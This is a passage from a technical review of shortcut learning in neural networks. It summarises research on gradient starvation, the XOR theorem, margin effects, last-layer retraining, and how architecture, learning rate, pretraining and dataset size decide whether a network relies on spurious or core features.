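The small gap may also have a simpler cause than the background. Waterbirds appear in 23.2% of the training images, but the shortcut label counts those on land as landbirds, which lowers the share to 22.0%. This makes the shortcut label slightly closer to a rule that calls every bird a landbird. If the kernel's leading eigenvector is nearly constant, as Jacot and colleagues found for MNIST, this difference alone could raise the availability by up to 0.026, more than the measured gap.

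Another experiment by Lim and colleagues shows that class imbalance can make the score misleading. They made the birds 40% smaller and trained ResNet-18 from random weights to give the background more influence. This time they also scored a label based on the background alone. Its availability stayed below that of the true labels, and the network learned it more slowly early in training. But by the end, the network's test answers matched the background label more closely than the true labels or the original shortcut label.

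The network had begun by classifying every bird as a landbird, and this rule acted as another shortcut. It raised the scores of the true labels and the original shortcut label, which are both closer to it than the background label is. Lim and colleagues suspect that the background prevailed later because it was more predictive. It matches the label in 95% of the training images, while classifying every bird as a landbird is correct in only about 78%.

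## What happens to the intended feature once the shortcut is learned?

A network that calls a gull in a forest a landbird may have failed to learn what waterbirds look like, may still be learning it slowly, or may have learned it and given it too little weight. A conflict test gives the same result in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Longer training helps only if the network is still learning the core feature, and changing how it weighs its features helps only if it has already learned that one.

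### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss. With labels y = +1 and y = −1 and a network output f(x), the loss on one example is

log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y·f(x)

An example's margin, m, is positive when the network is right and grows with the network's confidence. The gradient of the loss with respect to the output has magnitude 1/(1 + e^m), which determines how strongly the example pulls on the weights. This magnitude is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.12 at a margin of 2 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. If the background alone gives a photograph a margin of 5, the photograph pulls about 75 times less than it did at the start on all the weights, including those that could learn to detect a beak.

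*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and warned that networks would fail to learn rare but very informative features. Its calculations assumed a single training point per class. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a formal definition for very wide networks with a fixed kernel. They split the training data into features, each with a strength s, and calculate the trained network's response z to each one. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the final response to feature 2:

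dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

This provably happens when feature 1 is stronger and the two features overlap in the training examples. The proof assumes a penalty on large weights and only slight overlap, so each feature belongs mainly to its own examples. A background and a bird overlap much more, because both appear in every photograph.

Their demonstration uses two classes of points in a plane and a network with 500 hidden units. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, which opened a narrow gap between the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

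Penalising the square of the network's outputs brought the intended feature back. Pezeshki and colleagues call this penalty spectral decoupling, because in their equations it stops the learning of one feature from affecting the learning of another. They also note that starvation, the neglect of weaker features, may prevent overfitting if new data contain the same dominant feature.

### The XOR theorem

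Minority examples counteract starvation because the shortcut gives them negative margins, and at a margin of −2 an example's pull is 0.88. Whether the network learns the core feature should therefore depend on the number of minority examples. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by LaBonte and Muthukumar, analyses this for a nonlinear network without assuming a fixed kernel.

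Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match. This rule is called exclusive-or (XOR), and neither number alone predicts the label. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label in all but a fraction q of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. The network has one layer of ReLU units and trains on the logistic loss, the two-class cross-entropy above, with new examples at every step.

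Each unit has an input weight on the spurious number and an output weight. If the two have the same sign, the unit pushes the answer towards the spurious number. If they differ, training very quickly flips the sign of the input weight, so the signs come to match in every unit.

The spurious weights then grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR pair can also grow in proportion to their size, but the spurious weights receive an additional push that is larger by a factor of roughly √d. This early advantage is enough to make the network's output depend almost entirely on the spurious number.

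Suppression lasts for most of the training run. The margins on majority examples are large, so these examples contribute little to the gradient. The spurious weights keep growing, but more slowly, and the growth of the XOR weights slows exponentially as the average margin increases.

By the theorem, as d increases, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group after about as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the spurious feature. The shortcut therefore prevents the network from learning XOR in that many steps, but the theorem doesn't rule out the network learning it later.

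The theorem also requires q to shrink faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer. The reason lies in the rule for the spurious weights, whose growth in this last phase is proportional to

1 − q − 1/(1 + e^(−γ))

where γ is the average size of the margins. Growth stops at γ = ln((1 − q)/q), which is about 2.2 when q is 10% and 4.6 when q is 1%. If q stays constant as d increases, the margins eventually pass this point and the spurious weights start to shrink, which weakens the suppression.

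For constant q, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation instead of a full proof. With 100 inputs and a large enough q, several units began to learn XOR around step 500, and larger minority shares eventually led to perfect classification of both groups. Some units came to respond to XOR and others to the spurious number, and the network never completely lost the spurious feature.

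Their calculation follows a single unit whose spurious weight has stopped growing. The XOR weight overtakes it at

τ = ln(√γ* / w₀) / (2q(1 − q)γ*), with γ* = ln((1 − q)/q)

τ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and w₀ is the size of the XOR weight at the start of this stage. For w₀ = 0.01, τ is about 13 when the minority share is 10%, 59 when it is 1% and 404 when it is 0.1%. On this account, the delay is finite for any fixed share of exceptions but grows without limit as that share approaches zero.

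### How long is the delay?

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derive a simple factor for the slowdown. Suppose part of the network already predicts the label as well as the spurious feature allows. The margin is then ln((1 − q)/q) on majority examples and minus that on minority examples. Each majority example has a pull of q, and each minority example has a pull of 1 − q. The average pull is

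(1 − q)·q + q·(1 − q) = 2q(1 − q)

Once a network has learned the shortcut, the gradient for the intended feature shrinks. Suppose a classifier is trained with logistic loss on two equally common classes. The intended feature always matches the label, and the shortcut matches it on all but a fraction q of the examples. If the network relies only on the shortcut and is well calibrated, its predicted probability is off by q on most examples and by 1 − q on the exceptions, so the average error is 2q(1 − q). Without the shortcut, the average error would be 0.5, so the gradient for the intended feature is 4q(1 − q) times what it would otherwise be. This factor is 0.36 when 10% of the examples are exceptions, 0.19 when 5% are and 0.04 when 1% are. However rare the exceptions are, they supply half of the remaining gradient.

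In one of their experiments, the core feature was the product of ten inputs, each +1 or −1, and the spurious feature was the product of four others. The two features agreed in 90% of examples. The network had 100 hidden units and, as in the XOR study, saw new examples throughout training. It learned the four-input product first and the ten-input product later.

Simpler spurious features delayed the core feature more, but even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the delay increased sharply. In the formula, the gradient similarly keeps 96% of its size when 40% of the examples are exceptions and 75% when 25% are, but very little when exceptions are rare. Even when the features agreed 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

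Here too the hidden units divided into two groups, one for each feature. When the features agreed only about 60% of the time, the spurious feature faded as the network learned the core feature. When they agreed much more often, it persisted. Qiu and colleagues explain this with the loss of a network in which the core feature contributes γ_c to the margin and the spurious feature contributes γ_s:

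(1 − q)·log(1 + e^(−γ_c − γ_s)) + q·log(1 + e^(−γ_c + γ_s))

With 10% exceptions, the best γ_s is 2.2 when γ_c is 0 and falls only to about 1.1 as γ_c increases. The spurious feature therefore still helps the network after it has begun to classify every example correctly. In the earlier linear model trained on squared error, by contrast, the spurious weight was almost zero by step 75.

The delay can become permanent in a small network. Qiu and colleagues show that a unit with a large enough spurious weight receives no gradient for the core feature. If the shortcut takes up too many units, the network may not have enough left to learn anything else.

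A network doesn't always learn the shortcut and the intended feature one after the other. With "staircase" functions, which networks learn in stages from simple parts to complex ones, the network learned parts of both features at the same time. This is a problem for methods that use a network's early errors to find minority examples.

### Memorising the exceptions

In both of these studies the network kept receiving new examples, so memorising the noise in old ones would not have helped. Real training sets are finite, so a network can fit each exception to the shortcut by memorising its irrelevant details. Once it has done so, training on that example no longer strengthens the core feature.

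*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows this in a linear model. One input always equals the label. A second input, the shortcut, is ten times as large but agrees with the label only 90% of the time. Another 298 inputs are noise. The researchers trained the model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. After 50,000 epochs, the model classified every training example correctly but still got less than half of the test examples right. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when it didn't.

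They attribute this to a tendency toward large margins. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually approaches the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights (measured by the sum of their squares) that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

A smaller example shows why these weights can favour the shortcut. Suppose there are 1,000 noise inputs and only ten exceptions to the shortcut. A model that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1, so its sum of squared weights is 1. A model that uses the shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1, which contributes 0.01 to the sum, but this leaves the ten exceptions with margins of −1. Raising each margin to +1 through that exception's own noise pattern adds about 4 × 10/1,000 = 0.04. The total is 0.05, a twentieth of the sum for the correct rule. Chance overlaps between the noise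 patterns increase this total, but by far too little to change the outcome.

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise inputs relative to the number of exceptions to the shortcut. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. In the same setting, a linear model that gives every training example the same margin must use only the core feature, provided there are more examples than inputs. They propose losses that rise again once a margin passes a threshold, and report that these reduce shortcut learning in image and language tasks. Like spectral decoupling, these losses discourage very large outputs.

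Lim and colleagues concluded from their Waterbirds results that the preference for large margins cannot fully explain why networks rely on shortcuts. LaBonte and Muthukumar also cite an analysis in which networks learn spurious features early under squared error, which does not reward ever larger margins. The margin account better explains why a shortcut persists through long training than why the network learns it first.

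### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier is usually a linear classifier on the network's internal features. In a method they call deep feature reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues retrain only this layer, using a small dataset in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. If retraining greatly improves accuracy on minority examples, the network must already have represented the core feature, or something close to it.

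*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) applied the method to Waterbirds and to photographs of skin lesions, to be classified as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign photographs contained a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones did. In the test set, the researchers inserted patches into photographs of malignant lesions. They used a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16).

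| Network | Images | Worst-group accuracy before | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Waterbirds | 46% | 82% |
| ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds | 66% | 86% |
| ResNet-18 | Skin lesions | 37% | 71% |
| ViT-B/16 | Skin lesions | 16% | 76% |

The networks had learned much of what they needed to recognise malignant lesions with patches, even though the original training set contained none. About half of the benign photographs had no patch, so the networks had to use something else, such as the lesion, to classify those.

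*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used the same method to compare ordinary training with group DRO, which minimises the loss on the group with the highest loss. The two performed similarly once the last layer was retrained. Group DRO's advantage came mostly from better weights in the last layer rather than from learning the core feature better.

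These results show that the core feature is present, but it may have come from pretraining rather than from training on data with the shortcut. All the networks in the table had been pretrained on ImageNet, and Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining strongly affects the quality of the features. Le and colleagues trained a pretrained ResNet-18 on a version of Waterbirds with no minority images. It classified 34% of landbirds on water as landbirds, compared with 6% of waterbirds on water. The bird therefore affected the answer, probably because of pretraining, even though the background alone was enough to classify every training image.

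### Where the spurious feature sits

Qiu and colleagues found that when they retrained the last layer of image networks to predict the core feature, it gave large weights to mostly different units than when they retrained it to predict the spurious feature. They use this separation to explain why retraining works. The new last layer reduces the weights from the spurious units relative to those from the core units.

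Le and colleagues found more mixing of the spurious and intended features. For each unit near the end of the network, they made a heat map of the parts of the image that influence it and calculated how much of the highlighted area fell on the spurious feature. In the convolutional network trained on skin lesions, this score ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some units consistently responded to the spurious patch and others to the lesion, while units with intermediate scores responded to the patch in some images and the lesion in others. Disconnecting the units with scores above 0.7 raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%.

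Retraining the last layer set 80% of its weights to zero, but the average score of the units still in use fell only from 0.40 to 0.39. The method found a better combination of units without specifically removing the spurious ones. This conflicts with Qiu and colleagues' explanation, though the two groups measured different things. A heat map shows where a unit responds but not what it detects there. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) also found that some spurious features survived retraining on medical images, and notes that the reliability of such maps is debatable.

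Spurious information is also present in earlier layers. Le and colleagues pruned the skin-lesion network to try to remove whatever encoded the patch. The patch then made little difference to accuracy, but accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%, so the removed connections had also carried useful information about the lesions. In the transformer, units were less clearly specialized for either feature, and some attention heads connected the lesion with the patch.

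The core feature may also be easier to find in earlier layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes lose important information before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on features selected from all layers and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### When is the core feature blocked?

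If training keeps supplying new examples with a fixed share of exceptions to the shortcut, the shortcut only delays learning of the core feature, at least in the simple networks studied so far. The core feature is blocked only if the exceptions stop contributing gradient. This can happen because the network memorises them, because it has no units left that can respond to them, or because the shortcut is perfect and there are no exceptions, in which case the factor 4q(1 − q) is zero.

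A network retains some information about the intended feature even when the shortcut is perfect. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) tested this on images combining handwritten digits with photographs. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 49.24% to 68.12%, well short of the 87.75% a baseline network reached. The network could still tell broad categories such as vehicles and animals apart 96.83% of the time, so it had mainly lost the finer distinctions.

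Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reused Shah and colleagues' images, which pair digits with cars or trucks. A four-layer fully connected network again did not use the photographs. Yunis then trained a series of new networks on the same images, each time preventing every layer's weights from using the three strongest directions that layer had learned in each earlier round. The networks in early rounds learned finer details of the digits. In later rounds, swapping the cars and trucks caused errors on more than 60% of the images, so those networks relied on the photographs.

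It is less certain how much information about the photographs the early networks represented but did not use. A probe on their middle layers distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for networks from later rounds, but the 69.3% figure had a spread of 3.9 points. Yunis also suspects that both figures are too high, because the probe was large enough to learn part of the task on its own.

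## How much do architecture and training settings matter?

Two networks trained on the same images can rely on different features, as the comparison of gradient descent with Muon showed. A change in architecture or training settings may reverse a network's preference between two features, or only make it stronger or weaker. These effects are hard to separate when the core feature is more predictive and the spurious one more available, because a setting that only gives availability more influence can then determine which feature the network relies on.

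### Depth, width and activation function

Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks and nonlinear networks were more biased towards the amplified shortcut in their artificial data. They tested depth using fully connected ReLU networks of various depths and widths, but drew no conclusion about width.

The experiment comparing activation functions used a network of depth 2 with 128 units per layer, keeping the data and starting weights the same. ReLU and tanh units both produced more bias than linear ones, and a single hidden layer of either kind was enough to increase the bias. ReLU grows without limit for positive inputs while tanh levels off, so the bias does not depend on ReLU's particular shape.

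In these experiments, depth and nonlinearity strengthened a preference for the more available feature. Other evidence suggests that the activation function can also affect which features networks learn first. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier research that found a simplicity bias in networks with random weights and attributed it to activation functions such as ReLU. Teney and colleagues' finding that networks with special activation functions prefer complex functions is consistent with this explanation.

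The choice of optimiser also changed which feature the network relied on, so the activation function cannot be the whole explanation. The results of Dragutinović and colleagues with faint pixels contradict earlier papers' claim that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent rely on spurious features more than those trained with the optimisers Muon or Adam.

### Does a larger network rely more on the shortcut?

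A network is overparameterised if it has many more parameters than it needs to fit every training example. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of network size on two image tasks, Waterbirds and recognising blond hair in CelebA, where hair colour is correlated with gender. They weighted the training examples so that each of the four groups counted equally in the loss.

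For CelebA, they made a ten-layer convolutional network up to 96 times as wide. For Waterbirds, they passed the features from a pretrained network through between 1 and 10,000 random ReLU units and trained a linear classifier on the result. Larger models had a lower average error but a higher error on the worst group:

| Dataset | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group test error, models that fit every training example |
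|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% for the largest |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The researchers suggest that large models tend towards solutions that require memorising fewer examples. They tested this on 3,000 artificial examples with 100 core inputs and 100 spurious inputs. The spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of examples. Each core input equalled the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with variance 100, while the noise in the spurious inputs had variance of only 1.

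A rule that averages the core inputs is right about 84% of the time, which leaves about 480 examples to memorise. A rule that averages the spurious inputs leaves fewer, because it fails only on the 300 minority examples. A small model cannot memorise that many examples, and it must avoid the spurious rule because the minority groups make up half of the weighted loss.

The simulation results were consistent with this explanation. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. Large models also did best when the majority and minority groups were equal in size, in which case the spurious rule would leave 1,500 examples to memorise.

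But the harm from size depends on the reweighting. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy was poor at every size without it. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary training with two families of convolutional network and the language model BERT. They varied width or depth and started from random or pretrained weights. Larger models were no worse on the worst group and sometimes better. Larger pretrained models consistently did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

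*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that once a network has fitted the shortcut, the minority examples supply a larger share of the gradient, so capable models can overcome the shortcut. However, the network might memorise those examples instead. The paper also cites You and colleagues, who traced the fitting of minority examples to a small subset of neurons.

### Do some architectures resist shortcuts better?

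Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, compared fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. They added a 4×4-pixel white patch to every training image in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The patch's position indicated the class. They then compared accuracy on test images with and without the patch.

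All three architectures were almost perfectly accurate with the patch and much less accurate without it. On all four datasets, the gap was largest for the transformer and smallest for the convolutional network. Suhail and Sethi plot these gaps without stating their sizes. Longer training widened the gap.

They also trained a generator to produce images that each network would classify confidently, as a rough picture of what the network had learned. The images for the convolutional networks had coherent features of the class, while those for the transformers were badly distorted and dominated by traces of the patch.

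The ranking may be specific to this shortcut. The patches for different classes differed only in position, which is hard for convolutional networks to use, as Geirhos and colleagues noted about the stars and moons. A network that is worse at recognising the objects would also lose more accuracy when the patch disappears, even if it were no more prone to learning the patches. A fair comparison would need each network's accuracy after training on images without patches.

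In other results, the ranking of architectures depends on the dataset. Le and colleagues found that a pretrained transformer did better than a pretrained convolutional network on the worst group of Waterbirds but worse on the worst group of skin lesions.

Scimeca and colleagues found the same ranking of colour, scale and shape in three architectures, but the strength of these preferences can still differ greatly, since only their convolutional network made noticeable use of the weaker features. Their ranking also left out position, so it does not show whether convolution changes the order when position is the shortcut.

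A more careful comparison would combine several tests. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) covers convolutional networks and transformers, including models pretrained without labels or on images with captions. In its conflict tests, the object and an added texture point to different classes. Other tests suppress the texture to check whether the model can recognise the object without it, or suppress the object to check whether the texture alone can produce an answer.

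### The learning rate can change the winner

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues found that larger learning rates made networks rely less on spurious features. They usually trained each network at a constant rate until it classified every training image correctly. They tried higher rates across networks until training failed or accuracy dropped sharply.

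Three of their datasets had ten classes. The first was a version of Colored MNIST. In the second, Double MNIST, the left digit was the core feature and a brighter digit on the right was the spurious one. The third paired CIFAR-10 photographs, the core feature, with MNIST digits, the spurious one. The spurious feature disagreed with the label in 2.5% of training images in the first two datasets and 10% in the third (25% for the fully connected network). In the test images, it was unrelated to the label.

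The paper's supplement gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across the rates tried, mostly averaged over at least three runs:

| Network | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | Photographs with digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 72.7–76.1% | 69.3–72.5% | 35.2–35.4% |
| Convolutional, similar to VGG11 | 88.2–91.5% | 84.0–94.6% | 24.5–41.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 68.3–91.5% | 85.4–95.6% | 26.2–47.5% |
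| ResNet-50 | 55.7–86.4% | 42.0–95.7% | 23.3–34.4% |

The learning rate had little effect on the fully connected network but a large effect on ResNet-50. On Colored MNIST, ResNet-50 was 17 points behind the fully connected network when each used its worst learning rate, and 10 points ahead when each used its best. Comparing architectures at a single learning rate can therefore be misleading.

On Double MNIST, the learning rate changed which feature dominated in ResNet-50. At one rate, overall accuracy was 42%. The two digits in a test image belong to the same class about one time in ten. If the network got all of those images right, it was right on only about 36% of the images whose digits conflict. At the best rate, it was right on at least 95% of the conflicting images.

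The effect also appeared with other optimisers, including Adam, and in a pretrained transformer on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have no deliberate shortcut, networks trained at higher learning rates were more accurate and relied less on the background. Barsbey and colleagues suggest that ordinary datasets contain hidden spurious correlations, and that high learning rates improve accuracy partly by reducing reliance on them.

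### Confident errors on minority examples

Large learning rates do not seem to prevent a network from learning the shortcut first. Barsbey and colleagues cite earlier research reporting that networks learn simple spurious features first at any learning rate. Their explanation covers the next stage, when the network is right on the majority examples and wrong on the minority ones.

A large learning rate makes the weights and outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident in both its correct and incorrect answers. Its errors then dominate the cross-entropy loss. If training multiplies all the outputs by k, the ratio of the loss on minority examples to the loss on majority examples grows roughly in proportion to k·e^(αk), where α is the original margin on majority examples.

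Suppose 2.5% of the examples are exceptions to the shortcut and the network relies entirely on the shortcut, with margins that are the same size on every example but negative on the exceptions. When the margins are 1 in size, the exceptions supply about 7% of the total pull on the outputs. They supply half at 3.7, where the network's confidence matches the shortcut's reliability, and 79% at 5. Overconfidence therefore has the same effect as giving the exceptions more weight in the training data, and the resulting large updates push the network away from the shortcut.

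Several observations support this explanation. In ResNet-18, final test accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of a batch's loss that came from minority examples. On Colored MNIST with a high learning rate, almost all the neurons that responded more to the digit than to the colour after about ten steps still did so at the end of training, while many that had responded more to colour no longer did. On CIFAR-10, a network whose learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.001 over the first 1,000 steps kept almost all the benefit of the high rate.

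These observations are mostly correlations, and Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete. They did find evidence against Puli and colleagues' suggestion that large learning rates help by making the margins more uniform. On Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, the average losses on majority and minority examples were closer at low learning rates than at high ones.

Suhail and Sethi found the opposite effect, with larger learning rates making all three architectures rely more on the patch. This is most likely because their patch indicated the correct class in every training image, so relying on it never produced the confident errors that could push a network away from the shortcut. Neither group tested this explanation, but adding a few images with misplaced patches to Suhail and Sethi's training data would test it.

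### Pretraining

A pretrained network has learned features before it sees the spurious correlation, so the core feature may be easier for it to use. For example, Lim and colleagues found that a pretrained network relied less on the colour of cats and dogs than one trained from scratch. Hermann and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes networks less sensitive to some changes in the image, which would alter the availability of the image's features. Their comparison on Waterbirds cannot isolate the effect of pretraining, because the pretrained network was also larger and only its last layer was trained.

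Large pretrained models still make errors due to spurious correlations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples with spurious correlations. It then tested them on types of correlation that were not in the fine-tuning data.

As the share of spurious examples in the mixture rose from 0% to 100%, both models became more accurate on the new spurious examples and less accurate on ordinary ones. The researchers suggest the models may have been using shortcuts to do well on ordinary examples. But each added spurious example replaced an ordinary one, so accuracy on ordinary examples may have fallen just because the models trained on fewer of them.

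### A difference that ordinary tests barely detect

Some architectural choices have little effect on familiar data but a large effect on unfamiliar data. In *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026) varied the function that a language model's attention heads use to weight earlier tokens. The usual function, softmax, makes the weights add up to 1, so giving one token more weight leaves less for the others. A sigmoid sets each weight independently.

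They trained small models in the style of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and 12 attention heads per layer, on text from the web. Between 0 and 12 of the heads in each layer used the sigmoid, and the rest used softmax. The researchers compared perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, averaged over five runs:

| Test text | All softmax | All sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Web text similar to the training data | 21.26 | 21.79 |
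| Tweets | 133.65 | 152.92 |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 104.98 | 76.86 |

Switching every head to the sigmoid raised perplexity by 2.5% on familiar text and by 14% on tweets, but lowered it by 27% on scientific papers. Across 15 kinds of unfamiliar text, the sigmoid tended to do better on long, technical documents and softmax on short, informal writing. Kang and colleagues suggest that this is because the relevant information is spread over many tokens in technical documents but concentrated in a few in short texts. They did not test which features the models relied on, so these differences are not evidence that either function makes a model more prone to shortcuts.

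## How does the training data decide which correlation wins?

Changing the training data can change which feature a network relies on, even if the architecture and training settings stay the same. The most obvious thing to change is the strength of the spurious correlation, and its effect seems to depend on a threshold. Qiu and colleagues point out that the gradient for a spurious feature can exceed that for the core feature only if the correlation is strong enough. Fazla and Hashemi's condition also implies a threshold, which is lower when the spurious feature is stronger.

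The number of exceptions matters as well as their share. A network can memorise ten exceptions among 200 photographs more easily than the 240 in Waterbirds, though both make up 5% of their datasets. Small datasets also contain correlations that arise by chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers a feature that is unrelated to the label and has two equally likely values. The probability that it takes the same value in all n examples of the rarer class is 2^(1−n), which is 1 in 512 for ten examples and about 1 in 500,000 for twenty. A photograph has many such features. Out of 10,000 independent ones, about 20 would be constant across ten examples, but probably none across twenty. Examples of the other class help rule out these features, but adding too many makes the classes more unequal and biases learning towards the more common class.

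Deleting the examples that carry a spurious correlation after a network has been trained may not remove their effect. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested two deletion methods on networks that had learned a spurious pattern from a few examples. One continued training without those examples, and the other estimated how the weights would differ without them and adjusted them to match. On three datasets, the networks still depended on the pattern about as much as before.

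### Learning as compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine the reliability of a feature, its complexity and the amount of data in one calculation. Suppose someone wants to send the labels of N photographs to a person who already has the photographs. The sender can transmit a rule for predicting the labels, followed by the information needed to correct the rule's errors. The total cost in bits is

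J = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y|x)

L(p) is the length of the rule p in bits, and p(y|x) is the probability that the rule gives to the correct label y of photograph x. Sending a label takes almost no bits when the rule gives it a probability near 100%, and one bit when the probability is 50%. The sum covers all N photographs, so the number of bits needed to correct errors grows with the dataset, but the sender transmits the rule only once. The hypothesis is that a trained network relies on the feature whose rule gives the shortest total message.

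Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe plus 0.2 bits per example to encode its errors, and the core rule takes 1,000 bits plus 0.05 bits per example. The per-example figures correspond to rules that are right about 97% and 99.4% of the time.

| Examples | Cost of the shortcut | Cost of the core rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 bits | 1,050 bits |
| 6,000 | 1,300 bits | 1,300 bits |
| 20,000 | 4,100 bits | 2,000 bits |

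The core rule becomes cheaper above 6,000 examples. In general, the switch comes at

N = (difference in rule length) / (difference in error cost per example)

If the shortcut were right 89% of the time, its errors would add about 0.5 bits per example, and the switch would come at 2,000 examples. If it were right 99% of the time, the switch would come at about 30,000. The number of exceptions at the switch varies much less, with about 220 for the 89% shortcut, 190 for the middle one and 300 for the 99% shortcut.

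In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, the network trains on new examples at every step, so a longer delay before the core feature takes over also means that the network needs more data. In the simplified calculation for a single unit, reducing the share of exceptions from 10% to 0.1%, a factor of 100, makes the delay only about 31 times as long. The network therefore trains on fewer exceptions in total before the core feature takes over.

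### When more data makes things worse

More data favours the rule that needs the fewest bits per example to encode its errors, which may not be the core rule. Suppose a third rule uses background details to identify where each photograph was taken, then applies a different shortcut for each place. It needs 5,000 bits plus 0.01 bits per example, so its total is lower than the core rule's above 100,000 examples. The network would then rely on the core rule only between 6,000 and 100,000 examples. With less data it would use the simple shortcut, and with more it would use a complicated rule that might fail in a new place.

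Marty and colleagues tested both switches on a variant of Colored MNIST. In the first test, the digit always determined the label, and colour matched the label in 75% of images. The compression account implies that the network should rely on colour when it has few examples and on the digit when it has more.

In the second test, they flipped 15% of the labels at random, so the digit was right only 85% of the time. Colour alone could not predict the label because its meaning was reversed in half the images, but a pattern in the last column of pixels showed which meaning applied. There were 50 patterns for each meaning, and a network that memorised all 100 could combine them with colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones. The account implies that in this test the network should switch from using the digit to using the patterns with colour as the dataset grows.

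To estimate the length of each rule, the researchers shuffled the other features so that only one was useful, then trained networks on larger and larger samples. Each network predicted the next batch of labels. The estimated length is the total number of extra bits needed to encode the labels using these predictions instead of the final network's. A feature therefore counts as simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

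Both tests used a fully connected network with two hidden layers. The researchers measured how much it relied on each feature by scrambling that feature, as Shah and colleagues did. In both tests, the network switched from relying on one feature to another at about the predicted dataset size, though more gradually than an ideal compressor would. In the second test, its reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and fell at larger ones.

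The experiments also varied the tasks. The switch should come earlier when colour is less reliable in the first test, and later when there are more patterns to memorise in the second. Across all the variations, the correlation between the predicted and observed dataset sizes was 0.976.

The prediction is impressive, but it is weaker evidence that networks prefer short programs, because the estimated lengths, like the complexity estimates of Scimeca and colleagues, measure how easily a network learns each feature on its own. The prediction also concerns networks trained on datasets of different sizes until they stopped improving, so it does not establish which feature a network learns first during a single run. The experiments covered only one small architecture and simple images, and the calculation assumes that each rule uses a separate set of features.

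The same calculation suggests why pretraining might help. A pretrained network already contains some of the information in the core rule, so describing the rest takes fewer bits. If pretraining cut the length of the core rule in the earlier example from 1,000 to 250 bits, the network would switch away from the shortcut at 1,000 examples instead of 6,000.

### Diversity without exceptions

Training data can steer a network away from a shortcut even when the shortcut is right on every example. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied one such case in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, and found that making the examples more varied led the network to the intended solution.

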